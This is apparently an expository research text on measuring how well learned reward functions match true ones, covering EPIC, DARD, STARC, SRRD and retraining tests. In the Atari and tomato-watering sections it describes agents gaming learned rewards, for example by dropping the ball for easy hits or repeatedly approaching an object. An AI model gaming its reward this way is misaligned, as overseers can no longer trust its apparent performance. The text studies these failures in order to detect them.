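The gold model could have biased the comparison between the two kinds of judge, because it was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family and may share preferences with the judges that did well. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the winning policy at its peak opened with the same line, which few readers would call good writing. Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the story from the verdict-only policy in 42 pairs, which is too close to an even split to confirm the result.

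## Measuring the distance between a learned reward and the true one

Held-out accuracy depends only on which item in each pair scores higher. A tester who has the true reward, such as the hidden reward of a simulator or a gold reward model, can learn more by comparing the learned reward with it directly. The result is a distance, which should be zero if the two rewards are interchangeable and grow as they diverge.

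The difficulty is finding a distance that ignores harmless differences but still registers the ones that would change an agent's behaviour.

### Why simple measures mislead

The most obvious measure is the average squared difference between the two rewards. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this can be large when the rewards rank policies identically and small when they rank them in opposite orders. Multiplying the delivery robot's rewards by 100 turns 10, 6 and 0 into 1,000, 600 and 0, but every policy keeps its rank. Rewards of 0.01, 0.006 and 0 differ from −0.01, −0.006 and 0 by at most 0.02, but the second set makes room C the best destination and room A the worst.

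Researchers in human–robot interaction often define a reward as a weighted sum of features and compare the learned weights with the user's. A common measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. It ignores scale, and a value of 1 means that the weights are in the same proportions. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show that it can still misjudge behaviour. In their example, a vehicle's user puts weights of 0.5 on a short path and 0.5 on a smooth ride. Two estimates of those weights have the same alignment but lead to different regret in two tasks that differ only in the location of the goal:

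| Estimated weights (short, smooth) | Alignment | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The table also shows a problem with judging an estimate by the behaviour it produces in one task. A tester who used only the first goal would choose the first estimate, and one who used only the second goal would choose the other. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that alignment can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the loss of true reward is unlimited, and that near-perfect behaviour in a training task guarantees nothing about behaviour in a test task.

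They also measured how common these problems are in three simulated tasks: steering a vehicle near people, driving on a road, and serving drinks with a robot arm. The average correlation between alignment and the share of the best possible reward that the robot earned was only 0.41 to 0.45. The average correlation between the shares earned in two versions of the same task was 0.44 for steering, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. But the reward estimates were random weights rather than the output of a learning method, so these figures may not apply to the smaller errors a good learner makes.

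Another approach is to score a set of episodes with both rewards and correlate the returns. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the correlation, but potential shaping can. If every episode ends at zero potential, shaping lowers each return by the potential of the episode's starting state. This does not affect the correlation if all episodes start in the same state, but if the starting state varies, the correlation can take almost any value.

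Suppose the robot starts at one of two docks with equal chance and is equally likely to go to each room. The true reward and its exact opposite have a return correlation of −1. If both are shaped with a potential of 20 at the first dock and 0 elsewhere, every episode from that dock loses 20 under both rewards, and the correlation rises to 0.76. Shaping can also make the correlation negative for two rewards with the same best policies. If one copy of the true reward has a potential of 20 at the first dock and another has −20, their correlation is −0.76.

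Gleave and colleagues found this error in a simple task where an agent moves along a line towards a target. Return correlation put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. But it gave reasonable results in two simulated robot tasks where all the rewards had similar shaping. In one of them, it detected a similarity between rewards for moving in the same direction that the researchers' own measure missed. Return correlation is easy to compute and can be a useful supplement, but a tester shouldn't rely on it alone.

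### How EPIC works

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, removes shaping before it compares anything. It does this by converting each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for a state, an action and a next state drawn independently from distributions the tester chooses, and E is the average over these draws. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state s′ and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state s. The last term is the same for every transition, so it only centres the result.

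If shaping raises the potential of s by 5, the reward R(s, a, s′) for every step out of s falls by 5. The average that the formula subtracts also falls by 5, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

An example with two positions, left and right, is small enough to check by hand. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving from left to right and 0 for any other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The shaped version of this reward uses a potential of 10 on the left and 0 on the right.

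| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | −1 | −0.275 |
| Left to right | 1 | −9 | 0.275 |
| Right to left | 0 | 9 | 0.225 |
| Right to right | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |

For the shaped reward, the average step out of the left position earns −5, the average step out of the right position earns 4.5, and the overall average is −0.25. The canonical value of moving from left to right is therefore −9 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 5 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275, the same as for the original reward. Before this conversion, the two reward columns have a correlation of −0.79, which makes them look nearly opposite.

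Next, the tester chooses a coverage distribution, which is the set of transitions to compare and how much weight each one gets. EPIC computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over those transitions. This correlation ignores scale, so a reward and its double count as the same. The last step converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. It is also half the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the canonical rewards after rescaling both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

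EPIC can detect the robot's error before anyone locks a door. The true rewards for rooms A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, and the learned rewards are 10, 0 and 6. If the averages weight the dock, the hallway and the three rooms equally, and the coverage distribution weights the robot's four possible steps equally, the correlation is 0.30 and the distance is 0.59. But if the coverage distribution includes only trips to A, the two rewards are equal on every transition it covers, so the distance is 0.

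Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, Path and Cliff, that favour the same route across a three-by-three grid unless the floor is slippery. Giving equal weight to every combination of state and action, they found an EPIC distance of 0.27. This corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 1 − 2 × 0.27², or about 0.85, so two rewards can be highly correlated and still favour different routes. EPIC also correctly gave a distance of 0 for two other rewards on the same grid that looked very different but were equivalent.

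EPIC is also faster than training policies. In the task on a line, 25 comparisons among five rewards took under two hours at full precision and 17 seconds at a lower precision. Training policies on the five rewards, with three runs each, would have taken over four hours.

Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is at most the sum of their distances to any third reward. If a gold reward model is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the gold model, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one.

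### Distances and returns in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts how well policies do in PointMaze, where an agent steers a point around a wall to a goal. They trained four rewards on data generated from the true reward. They fit one to the true reward's values by regression and another to comparisons of short clips. They trained the other two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues. One of these depended on the state alone, and the other on the state and action. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the measures give misleading results.

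They computed each distance with three coverage distributions, all from the training maze: random actions, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two with a 5% chance at each step. They then trained new policies on each reward in the training maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place. The returns for these policies are averages over nine training runs, and a return closer to zero is better.

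| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return of sampler | Return in training maze | Return in test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
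| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The regression and preference rewards were close to the true reward, and policies trained on them did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The AIRL rewards were much further away, and new policies trained on them failed in both mazes. A distance of 0.930 implies a correlation of −0.73 with the true reward. But the AIRL sampler policies returned about −5, so anyone who judged the two AIRL rewards by their samplers would have accepted both. The AIRL results also look better than a typical run would, because the researchers kept the best of five.

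The experiment shows that EPIC can separate good rewards from bad ones, but it gives little evidence about whether EPIC can rank good ones. The regression reward was closer to the true reward than the preference reward was, but training on the preference reward produced better policies in the test maze. These policies also beat the ones trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret at intermediate points in the rewards' training, and found that the two rose and fell together.

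They made the same comparisons with return correlation and with NPEC, which searches the rewards equivalent to the learned one for the version that differs least, on average, from the true reward.

| Reward | Return correlation, random | Return correlation, expert | Return correlation, mixture | NPEC, random | NPEC, expert | NPEC, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | <0.001 | 0.003 | <0.001 |
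| Regression | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.039 | <0.001 |
| Preferences | 0.025 | 0.360 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 1.333 | 0.010 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.549 | 0.523 | 0.240 | 0.817 | 2.706 | 0.488 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.803 | 0.722 | 0.964 | 1.067 | 2.040 | 1.039 |
| Mirage | 0.035 | <0.001 | 0.166 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.597 |

NPEC should never exceed 1, but it sometimes does because the search used to compute it is imprecise. NPEC and return correlation also depend heavily on coverage. By NPEC, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was with random actions, but only twice as far with expert coverage. For return correlation, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5. Switching coverage changed the EPIC distance of each of the four learned rewards by less than a factor of two and left their order the same.

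### How Mirage escapes

Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. This creates an incentive for a policy trained on Mirage to go there instead of to the goal, and the policy's return of about −30 is as bad as that of a policy trained on the worst AIRL reward.

With expert coverage, the EPIC distance of Mirage was 0.00005, far lower than that of any learned reward, because the expert heads for the goal and almost never passes the spot. With random actions, the distance was still only 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.035), because they rarely get the agent around the wall. That estimate was unstable, presumably because it depended on a few visits to the spot. The mixture raised the distance to 0.397 because its expert stretches carry the agent around the wall and its random stretches make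 it wander away from the goal.

More coverage isn't always better. Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad distributions. One drew states and next states independently, so most transitions were physically impossible, and another confined the agent to a tiny square that excluded the goal. In the square, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.705, nearly the same as the state-only AIRL reward's 0.713. Mirage's distance stayed below 0.05 with all four distributions. The researchers recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but even the mixture worked only because it happened to reach the right spot. A tester who doesn't know where the errors are should compute the distance with several distributions and investigate any reward whose distance changes sharply.

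### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the best policy for the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the best policies do. For every transition, K times its probability in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that the best policy for either reward makes that transition at any given time. If one of these policies is certain to make a transition at a particular time, and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of one in a thousand, K must be at least 1,000.

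Mirage is consistent with the bound. Its best policy goes to a spot the expert almost never visits, so K is enormous when the coverage distribution comes from the expert, and the bound guarantees nothing even at a distance of 0.00005. Fluri and colleagues found the same weakness in average test error, where the guarantee depended on the rarest state–action pair.

The condition is hard to check, because finding out which transitions the best policies visit requires the training that the distance was meant to avoid. Spreading the coverage evenly over all transitions satisfies the condition without training, but then K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 405 for a nine-cell grid with five actions. Leaving out impossible transitions lowers K, but the tester must be sure that they will stay impossible.

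The bound is also loose. K is at least 1, and regret cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns, so the bound adds no information unless D is below 1/8. In practice, D must usually be far lower. The maze experiment therefore gives better evidence than the theorem does that moderate distances are informative.

A large EPIC distance does not guarantee high regret in every environment. If the agent's actions don't affect the next state, all policies earn the same return, and even a completely wrong reward causes no regret. A large distance means the rewards disagree somewhere in the coverage distribution, but the disagreement may not matter for the intended use.

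### Transitions that cannot happen

To remove shaping, EPIC averages the reward over steps from each state to every other state, including steps the agent could never take. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that a learned reward's values for such steps are arbitrary. A home robot never teleports across a room, so its training data doesn't determine the reward for doing so.

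Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the steps:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Now S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Only the last term may still contain impossible steps, because S″ might not be reachable from S′, but the two states are usually close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

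Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. With random-action coverage, a policy trained on the true reward had an average return of 82.4 over five runs.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on possible steps, random noise on impossible ones | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression, trained on impossible steps too | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
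| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC put the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly, but the gap between 0.050 and 0.064 gives little indication of how much worse the preference reward was. The third row supports the paper's explanation of EPIC's error, since also training the regression reward on impossible steps cut its EPIC distance from 0.182 to 0.027. DARD also worked with a learned model of the arm's movements, which matters because a tester may not have an exact one.

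DARD did badly on PointMaze. With random coverage, it measured a distance of 0.195 between a regression reward and the true reward, while EPIC measured 0.015. With expert coverage, DARD measured 0.480. The agent moves so little in one step that neighbouring steps have nearly the same reward, so when DARD subtracts nearby rewards from each other, most of what remains is noise. Making each time step five times longer reduced the two DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048.

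The choice between EPIC and DARD depends on whether the environment's physics might change after the test. EPIC includes impossible steps because a new environment may make them possible. For example, if someone cuts a doorway through a wall, the reward for walking through that spot starts to matter. DARD is a better choice when the physics will stay the same.

### Steps that no policy can avoid

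Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's guarantee measures regret relative to the overall size of the reward. They argue that regret should be measured as a share of the range between the best and worst possible returns, and they prove that a small EPIC distance does not limit that share.

A variation on the delivery robot shows why. Suppose there is no room C, and the true reward gives 1,000 for the unavoidable step from the dock to the hallway, then 1 for entering room A and 0 for entering room B. The learned reward also gives 1,000 for the first step but swaps the values of A and B. With coverage spread evenly over all pairs of places, the EPIC distance is about 0.0008. Yet the robot goes to B and misses the only reward that depends on its choice. The distance is small because EPIC gives heavy weight to the agreement on the first step, even though the robot has no alternative to that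 step.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances designed to fix this. The first step removes shaping and also evens out the reward among the possible outcomes of each action, since moving reward between those outcomes does not change any policy's average return. One way to do this is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the next state that the environment produces after action a in state s, and V(s) is the average return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The second step divides the result by a measure of its size, and the third measures the distance between the two results.

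For the robot, the random policy gives the hallway a value of 0.5 and the dock a value of 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,000.45. The reward for the first step becomes 1,000 − 1,000.45 + 0.45 = 0. Under the true reward function, A's reward becomes 0.5 and B's becomes −0.5, and under the learned one the signs are reversed. The two reward functions are now exact opposites, so the distance between them is as large as possible.

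Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case regret is a small share of the range of possible returns, and a large distance means that some pair of policies produces a large regret on the same scale. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

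They also tested how well these distances predict regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC above. Measuring size and distance with absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of these measures can matter more than the method of removing shaping. With one combination of measures, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

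The advantage is less clear in large environments, where the tester has to estimate V with a neural network. In a robot arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, when it should have been 0. The distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is right, but a tester who saw only 0.90 would think the shaped copy was a poor reward. STARC also depends on the environment's dynamics, so the tester has to recompute it for each new environment.

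### Logs that miss most transitions

All of these methods assume that the tester can get the reward for any transition the formula needs. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider a tester who has only a log of transitions and their rewards. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions.

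The usual estimate for EPIC adds up the rewards in the log but divides by the number a complete log would contain, so the averages no longer cancel the shaping when transitions are missing. In an example with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues computed the canonical value of one transition 1,000 times with different random shaping. The value should have been the same every time. Its standard deviation was 0 with a complete log, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

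Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages mainly over transitions that follow the pattern of the log:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains states that follow s′, and S₂ contains states that follow s. S₃ contains every state in which a logged transition starts, and S₄ contains the states that follow those in S₃. S₅ and S₆ contain states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first three averages remove the shaping of s and s′ but introduce shaping from other states, which the last four averages cancel.

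Only the last two averages involve steps that may be mostly missing from the log. If the log has nearly all the other steps, SRRD's maximum possible error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's, and DARD's is two thirds of EPIC's. Each maximum is measured relative to the largest possible canonical reward for that method.

Nyanhongo and colleagues then compared a reward with a shaped copy of it, using logs sampled from a 20-by-20 grid and a similar task with moving obstacles. The correct distance was 0, and SRRD needed fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD to approach it. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the logs never contained more than 10% of all transitions, and EPIC did hardly better than correlating the raw rewards.

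They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards whose agents were known. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft II game scores, for example, SRRD identified 76.5% of agents correctly, EPIC 67.4% and DARD 69.5%. This is useful, but identifying an agent is a different task from predicting regret.

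| Distance | What it needs | Still valid if the dynamics change? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Rewards for any pair of states | Yes, if coverage includes the new transitions | Unreliable values on impossible steps |
| DARD | A model of the dynamics | No | Noise when neighbouring steps earn similar rewards |
| STARC | Sampled dynamics and the value of a fixed policy | No, but the tester can recompute it | Costly and imprecise in large environments |
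| SRRD | A log of transitions and rewards | No | No information about states missing from the log |

None of the repairs would make Mirage visible to a tester whose data never include the spot where it differs from the true reward.

### Testing without a true reward

When the true reward isn't available, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between several learned rewards, each trained with a different method or data, and looking for clusters. They argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods produced similar rewards. If researchers can then work out what one member of the cluster rewards, they can use the regret bound to infer something about the others.

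Agreement between learned rewards is weak evidence that they are correct if they share a source of error. Reward models trained on the same judges' comparisons may be close to each other because they have all learned those judges' mistakes. Disagreement is more informative because it reveals an error even when the true reward is unknown. If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward.

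*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) takes a different approach. The method starts from pairs of trajectories in which a judge preferred one to the other, builds a series of policies that should get steadily better, and checks whether the learned reward ranks them in the same order.

The first policy imitates the rejected trajectories. The method then uses the preferred trajectories to estimate Q(s, a), the true return from taking action a in state s and acting like an expert afterwards. Each new policy shifts probability towards actions with a higher Q:

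new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × exp((Q(s, a) − average Q under the old policy) / α)

The constant α controls the size of the shift. Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, every policy in the series is better than the one before. The tester runs all of them from the same starting states and ranks them by their return under the learned reward. The score is the average rank correlation between this order and the order of construction, so 1 means full agreement and −1 means the orders are reversed. Wang and colleagues report that, in grid and continuous control tasks, the score was a better measure of reward quality than existing ones.

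The method has to run the constructed policies in the environment or a simulator, though it doesn't train a policy on the learned reward. It also assumes all preferred trajectories come from one expert who acts optimally under the true reward. In human comparisons, the preferred option is often the better of two poor attempts. The estimate of Q then describes a mediocre policy, and the proof no longer applies.

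The series also includes only policies between the rejected behaviour and the preferred behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot's preferred trajectories go to A and its rejected ones go to C. The policies in the series shift gradually from C to A, and their return under the faulty learned reward rises from 5.4 to 9. The reward gets a perfect score of 1 even though it wrongly ranks C above B. To expose the error, the tester would need comparisons from a building where A is locked, with B as the preferred room and C as the rejected one. The learned reward would rank a series built from these comparisons in reverse order and score −1.

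## Training a new policy from the frozen reward

The distance between two rewards depends on which transitions the tester compares. When a new policy is trained, the transitions it reaches depend instead on the learned reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever that reward scores highly. The maze reward Mirage had a near-zero EPIC distance under two of three coverage distributions, but new policies trained on it failed.

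Testing a frozen reward by training a new policy on it takes at least one full training run, and usually dozens. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids retraining for this reason, and also argues that a trained policy shows only the behaviour a reward ranks highest. It instead measures how closely the learned reward's ranking of many trajectories matches the true reward's. This takes less compute and covers more behaviour, but it works only if the trajectories are diverse enough, and the worst errors tend to be in states that nobody thought to include.

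### The protocol

1. Freeze the learned reward. This includes any running averages that rescale its inputs or outputs, which would otherwise keep changing as the new policy visits new states.
2. Initialise a relearner with random weights and no stored experience.
3. Train it on the learned reward alone.
4. Score it with the true reward, which must play no part in training or in deciding when to stop.
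5. Compare its true return with the sampler's, and with that of a control policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget.

If the relearner does much worse than the sampler, the frozen reward was not enough to produce the sampler's behaviour. The control policy shows how much of the task a beginner can learn at all with this algorithm and budget. Adding a policy that acts at random gives the bottom of the scale:

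score = (relearner's return − random policy's return) / (control's return − random policy's return)

In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023), policies trained from scratch on a learned reward in a simulated maze earned 73.72% as much as policies trained on the true reward. A random policy earned close to zero, so the score is about 0.74. This result does not show whether the gap comes from errors in the learned reward or from slower training.

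Some testers freeze the reward but keep training the existing policy, which can also expose a fault. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), an agent continued training this way in a gridworld where its task was to water tomatoes. Its apparent reward rose well above what proper watering could achieve, while its true performance fell. But a policy that starts from good behaviour may never return to the states that a policy trained from scratch has to pass through.

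### Why a sampler can succeed on a reward that cannot teach a beginner

The sampler trains on a long series of rewards, each fitted to slightly newer behaviour. It is already competent by the time it reaches the final reward, so that reward only has to keep it competent, not teach it the task.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to a shortcut in modern inverse reinforcement learning. Older methods trained a policy to completion after every reward update, which repeatedly tested whether the reward could train a policy. Newer methods, including AIRL, save computation by alternating small updates to the policy and the reward, so they never test whether the final reward can train a new policy from scratch.

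The delivery robot shows how this can go wrong. Early in training, the sampler tries all three rooms, and the reward model correctly learns values of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. The sampler then settles on A, so all the new data come from trips to A. Further updates change the whole network, and with no trips to C to correct it, the value of C drifts up to 12. This error doesn't affect the sampler, because it no longer goes to C. A relearner starts by visiting every room, gets a reward of 12 in C and learns to go there. Its true return is 0, while the sampler's is still 9.

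Sapora and colleagues use three remedies. They keep the trajectories of all past policies so that the reward model retains what it learned from them. They average several reward models, each trained on a different policy's data, to reduce spuriously high rewards in unvisited states. They also occasionally reset the policy to random weights during reward learning, so that the data continue to include the mistakes of an untrained policy.

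They tested these remedies on simulated walking robots, using 100 expert trajectories for each. New policies trained on a conventionally learned reward ended with a negative return in the Ant environment, and in three others they stopped improving well below the expert's performance. The AIRL rewards in PointMaze had failed in the same way. With the remedies, retraining worked much better, though it was slow in some environments.

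A reward can also be hard to learn from even when its best policy is correct. Inverse reinforcement learning compares the expert's total return with the learner's, and potential shaping cancels out of that difference, so training does not favour well-shaped rewards over badly shaped ones. The ideal potential for each state is the best policy's return from there. For the robot's true reward, that is 9 at the dock and 10 in the hallway. With this shaping, the step into the hallway earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and entering A, B or C earns 0, −4 or −10. Every mistake is penalised immediately, so the robot never has to look more than one step ahead.

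Nobody knows these values in advance for a large task, so Sapora and colleagues searched for a good potential with an evolutionary method. In each of 300 generations, they trained policies with 64 variants and moved towards the variants that made the learned return rise fastest. In Ant, the final score was thousands of points higher than with the conventional reward. The method needs a fast simulator. Shaping also gives testers a useful check because it leaves the best policies unchanged. If a relearner fails on the frozen reward but succeeds once the tester adds shaping, the reward was slow to learn from rather than wrong.

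### Nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early retraining test. The policy first imitated an expert's demonstrations, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The game score served as the hidden true reward, and the researchers blacked it out on the screen so that the reward model could not use it. In most runs a simulated judge compared the clips by game score, and in others contractors compared them.

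Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a poor score. The reward model may fail to fit the comparisons, or the policy may fail to maximise the learned reward. Human judges may also make labelling mistakes, or want something different from what the game rewards.

To check for the first cause, they ran a trained policy, added up the learned and true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and plotted one total against the other. If the two rewards differ only by scale and a constant, the points lie on a straight line. With the simulated judge, the points for most games came reasonably close to a line, especially over the longer stretches.

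The plots were sometimes a better guide to the reward model's quality than its error on comparisons. In Enduro, a racing game, the reward model's training loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. The game awards points continuously, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the model could not predict which one the judge would pick. But it had learned what mattered, such as how bad a crash is, and the policy trained with it played well.

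Replacing the simulated judge with human contractors showed the effect of the two human causes. Results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers gave the simulated judge similar error rates, results got much worse only in Montezuma's Revenge, so mistakes alone do not explain the worse results in Breakout and Pong.

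In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the policy to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, though the game score doesn't penalize death, and the policy became passive. These comparisons are rough because each game had only one run with human judges at the full number of labels.

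Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was already trained, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the return under the learned reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

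The earlier plot for Montezuma's Revenge showed good agreement between the learned reward and the score, but it covered only the behaviour of a successful policy, and the new agent behaved differently. Ibarz and colleagues also point to timing, because the learned rewards matched the true ones less well over short stretches than over long ones, and in some games an agent could exploit a badly timed reward. For example, if a model gives the reward just before the agent picks up an object, the agent can earn it repeatedly by approaching the object and backing away.

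With continued feedback, these tricks did not last, because the judge saw them in new clips and marked them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward was frozen, and they take this as evidence for keeping people involved throughout training. The finding is good evidence for that, but it also means the sampler's success depended partly on ongoing corrections that the final reward did not fully capture.

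They also compared their original policies with policies trained directly on the game score:

| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

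The comparison favours the true reward, because the control policies received it at every step, while the judge saw less than 1% of the other agents' experience. It still helps interpret the collapses. The learned reward for Hero had produced only a third of the control's score even before it was frozen. The one for Private Eye had produced a higher score than the control, but it still failed to train a new agent once frozen.

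In Seaquest, the judge never made mistakes, so its comparisons showed which of two clips was better but not by how much. The reward model therefore learned too little about how much more some achievements are worth than others. The researchers had also removed the breaks between episodes, which left only a small penalty for running out of air, and the agents never learned to resurface.

### Better samplers with worse rewards

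McKinney and colleagues studied what makes these failures more or less likely, which Ibarz and colleagues had not done. They started with the running robot HalfCheetah. They fixed the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, for totals of up to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, with the sampler's algorithm and settings.

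With more training, the policies trained alongside the reward performed better, but new policies trained from the frozen reward performed worse. A tester who chose between the settings by how well the original policies performed would have picked the rewards that were worst at training new ones.

The likely reason is that a fast-improving sampler stops producing clips of bad behaviour. In an example run with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips came from high-return behaviour, while in one with 1 million steps they were spread over the whole range of returns. A new policy begins with clumsy, random movements, and the first reward model's training data included few comparisons showing which of these were better. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Adding clips from early policies to the 8-million-step data, without changing the sampler, would test it directly.

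The researchers used a gridworld to see the errors more clearly. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the 20 by 20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Because the environment is small, they could calculate a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training one, which rules out failed training as an explanation.

With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so the data included little from the other room, and the networks gave some outside cells spuriously high rewards. McKinney and colleagues call these reward delusions. If one of these cells has a higher learned reward than any cell inside, the best policy under the learned reward is to go to that cell and stay there.

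Averaging five reward networks removed the failures, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers hardly changed, so a tester who looked only at them would have missed the benefit.

Averaging can help so much because it shrinks the largest errors. Suppose that staying inside earns 10 per step and that a single network's errors in 200 outside cells are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the 200 will be about 11 on average, enough to attract the policy. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, and the highest error falls to about 5. Real networks trained on overlapping data share some of their errors, and averaging does not remove those.

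The effect of sampler training did not appear in a simpler gridworld, where the agent had to cross a ten-by-ten room to reach a corner with a reward of 10. Longer sampler training did not make the relearners worse, and they did slightly better than their samplers. But the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps, so the learned reward was getting worse in ways that did not affect the best policy.

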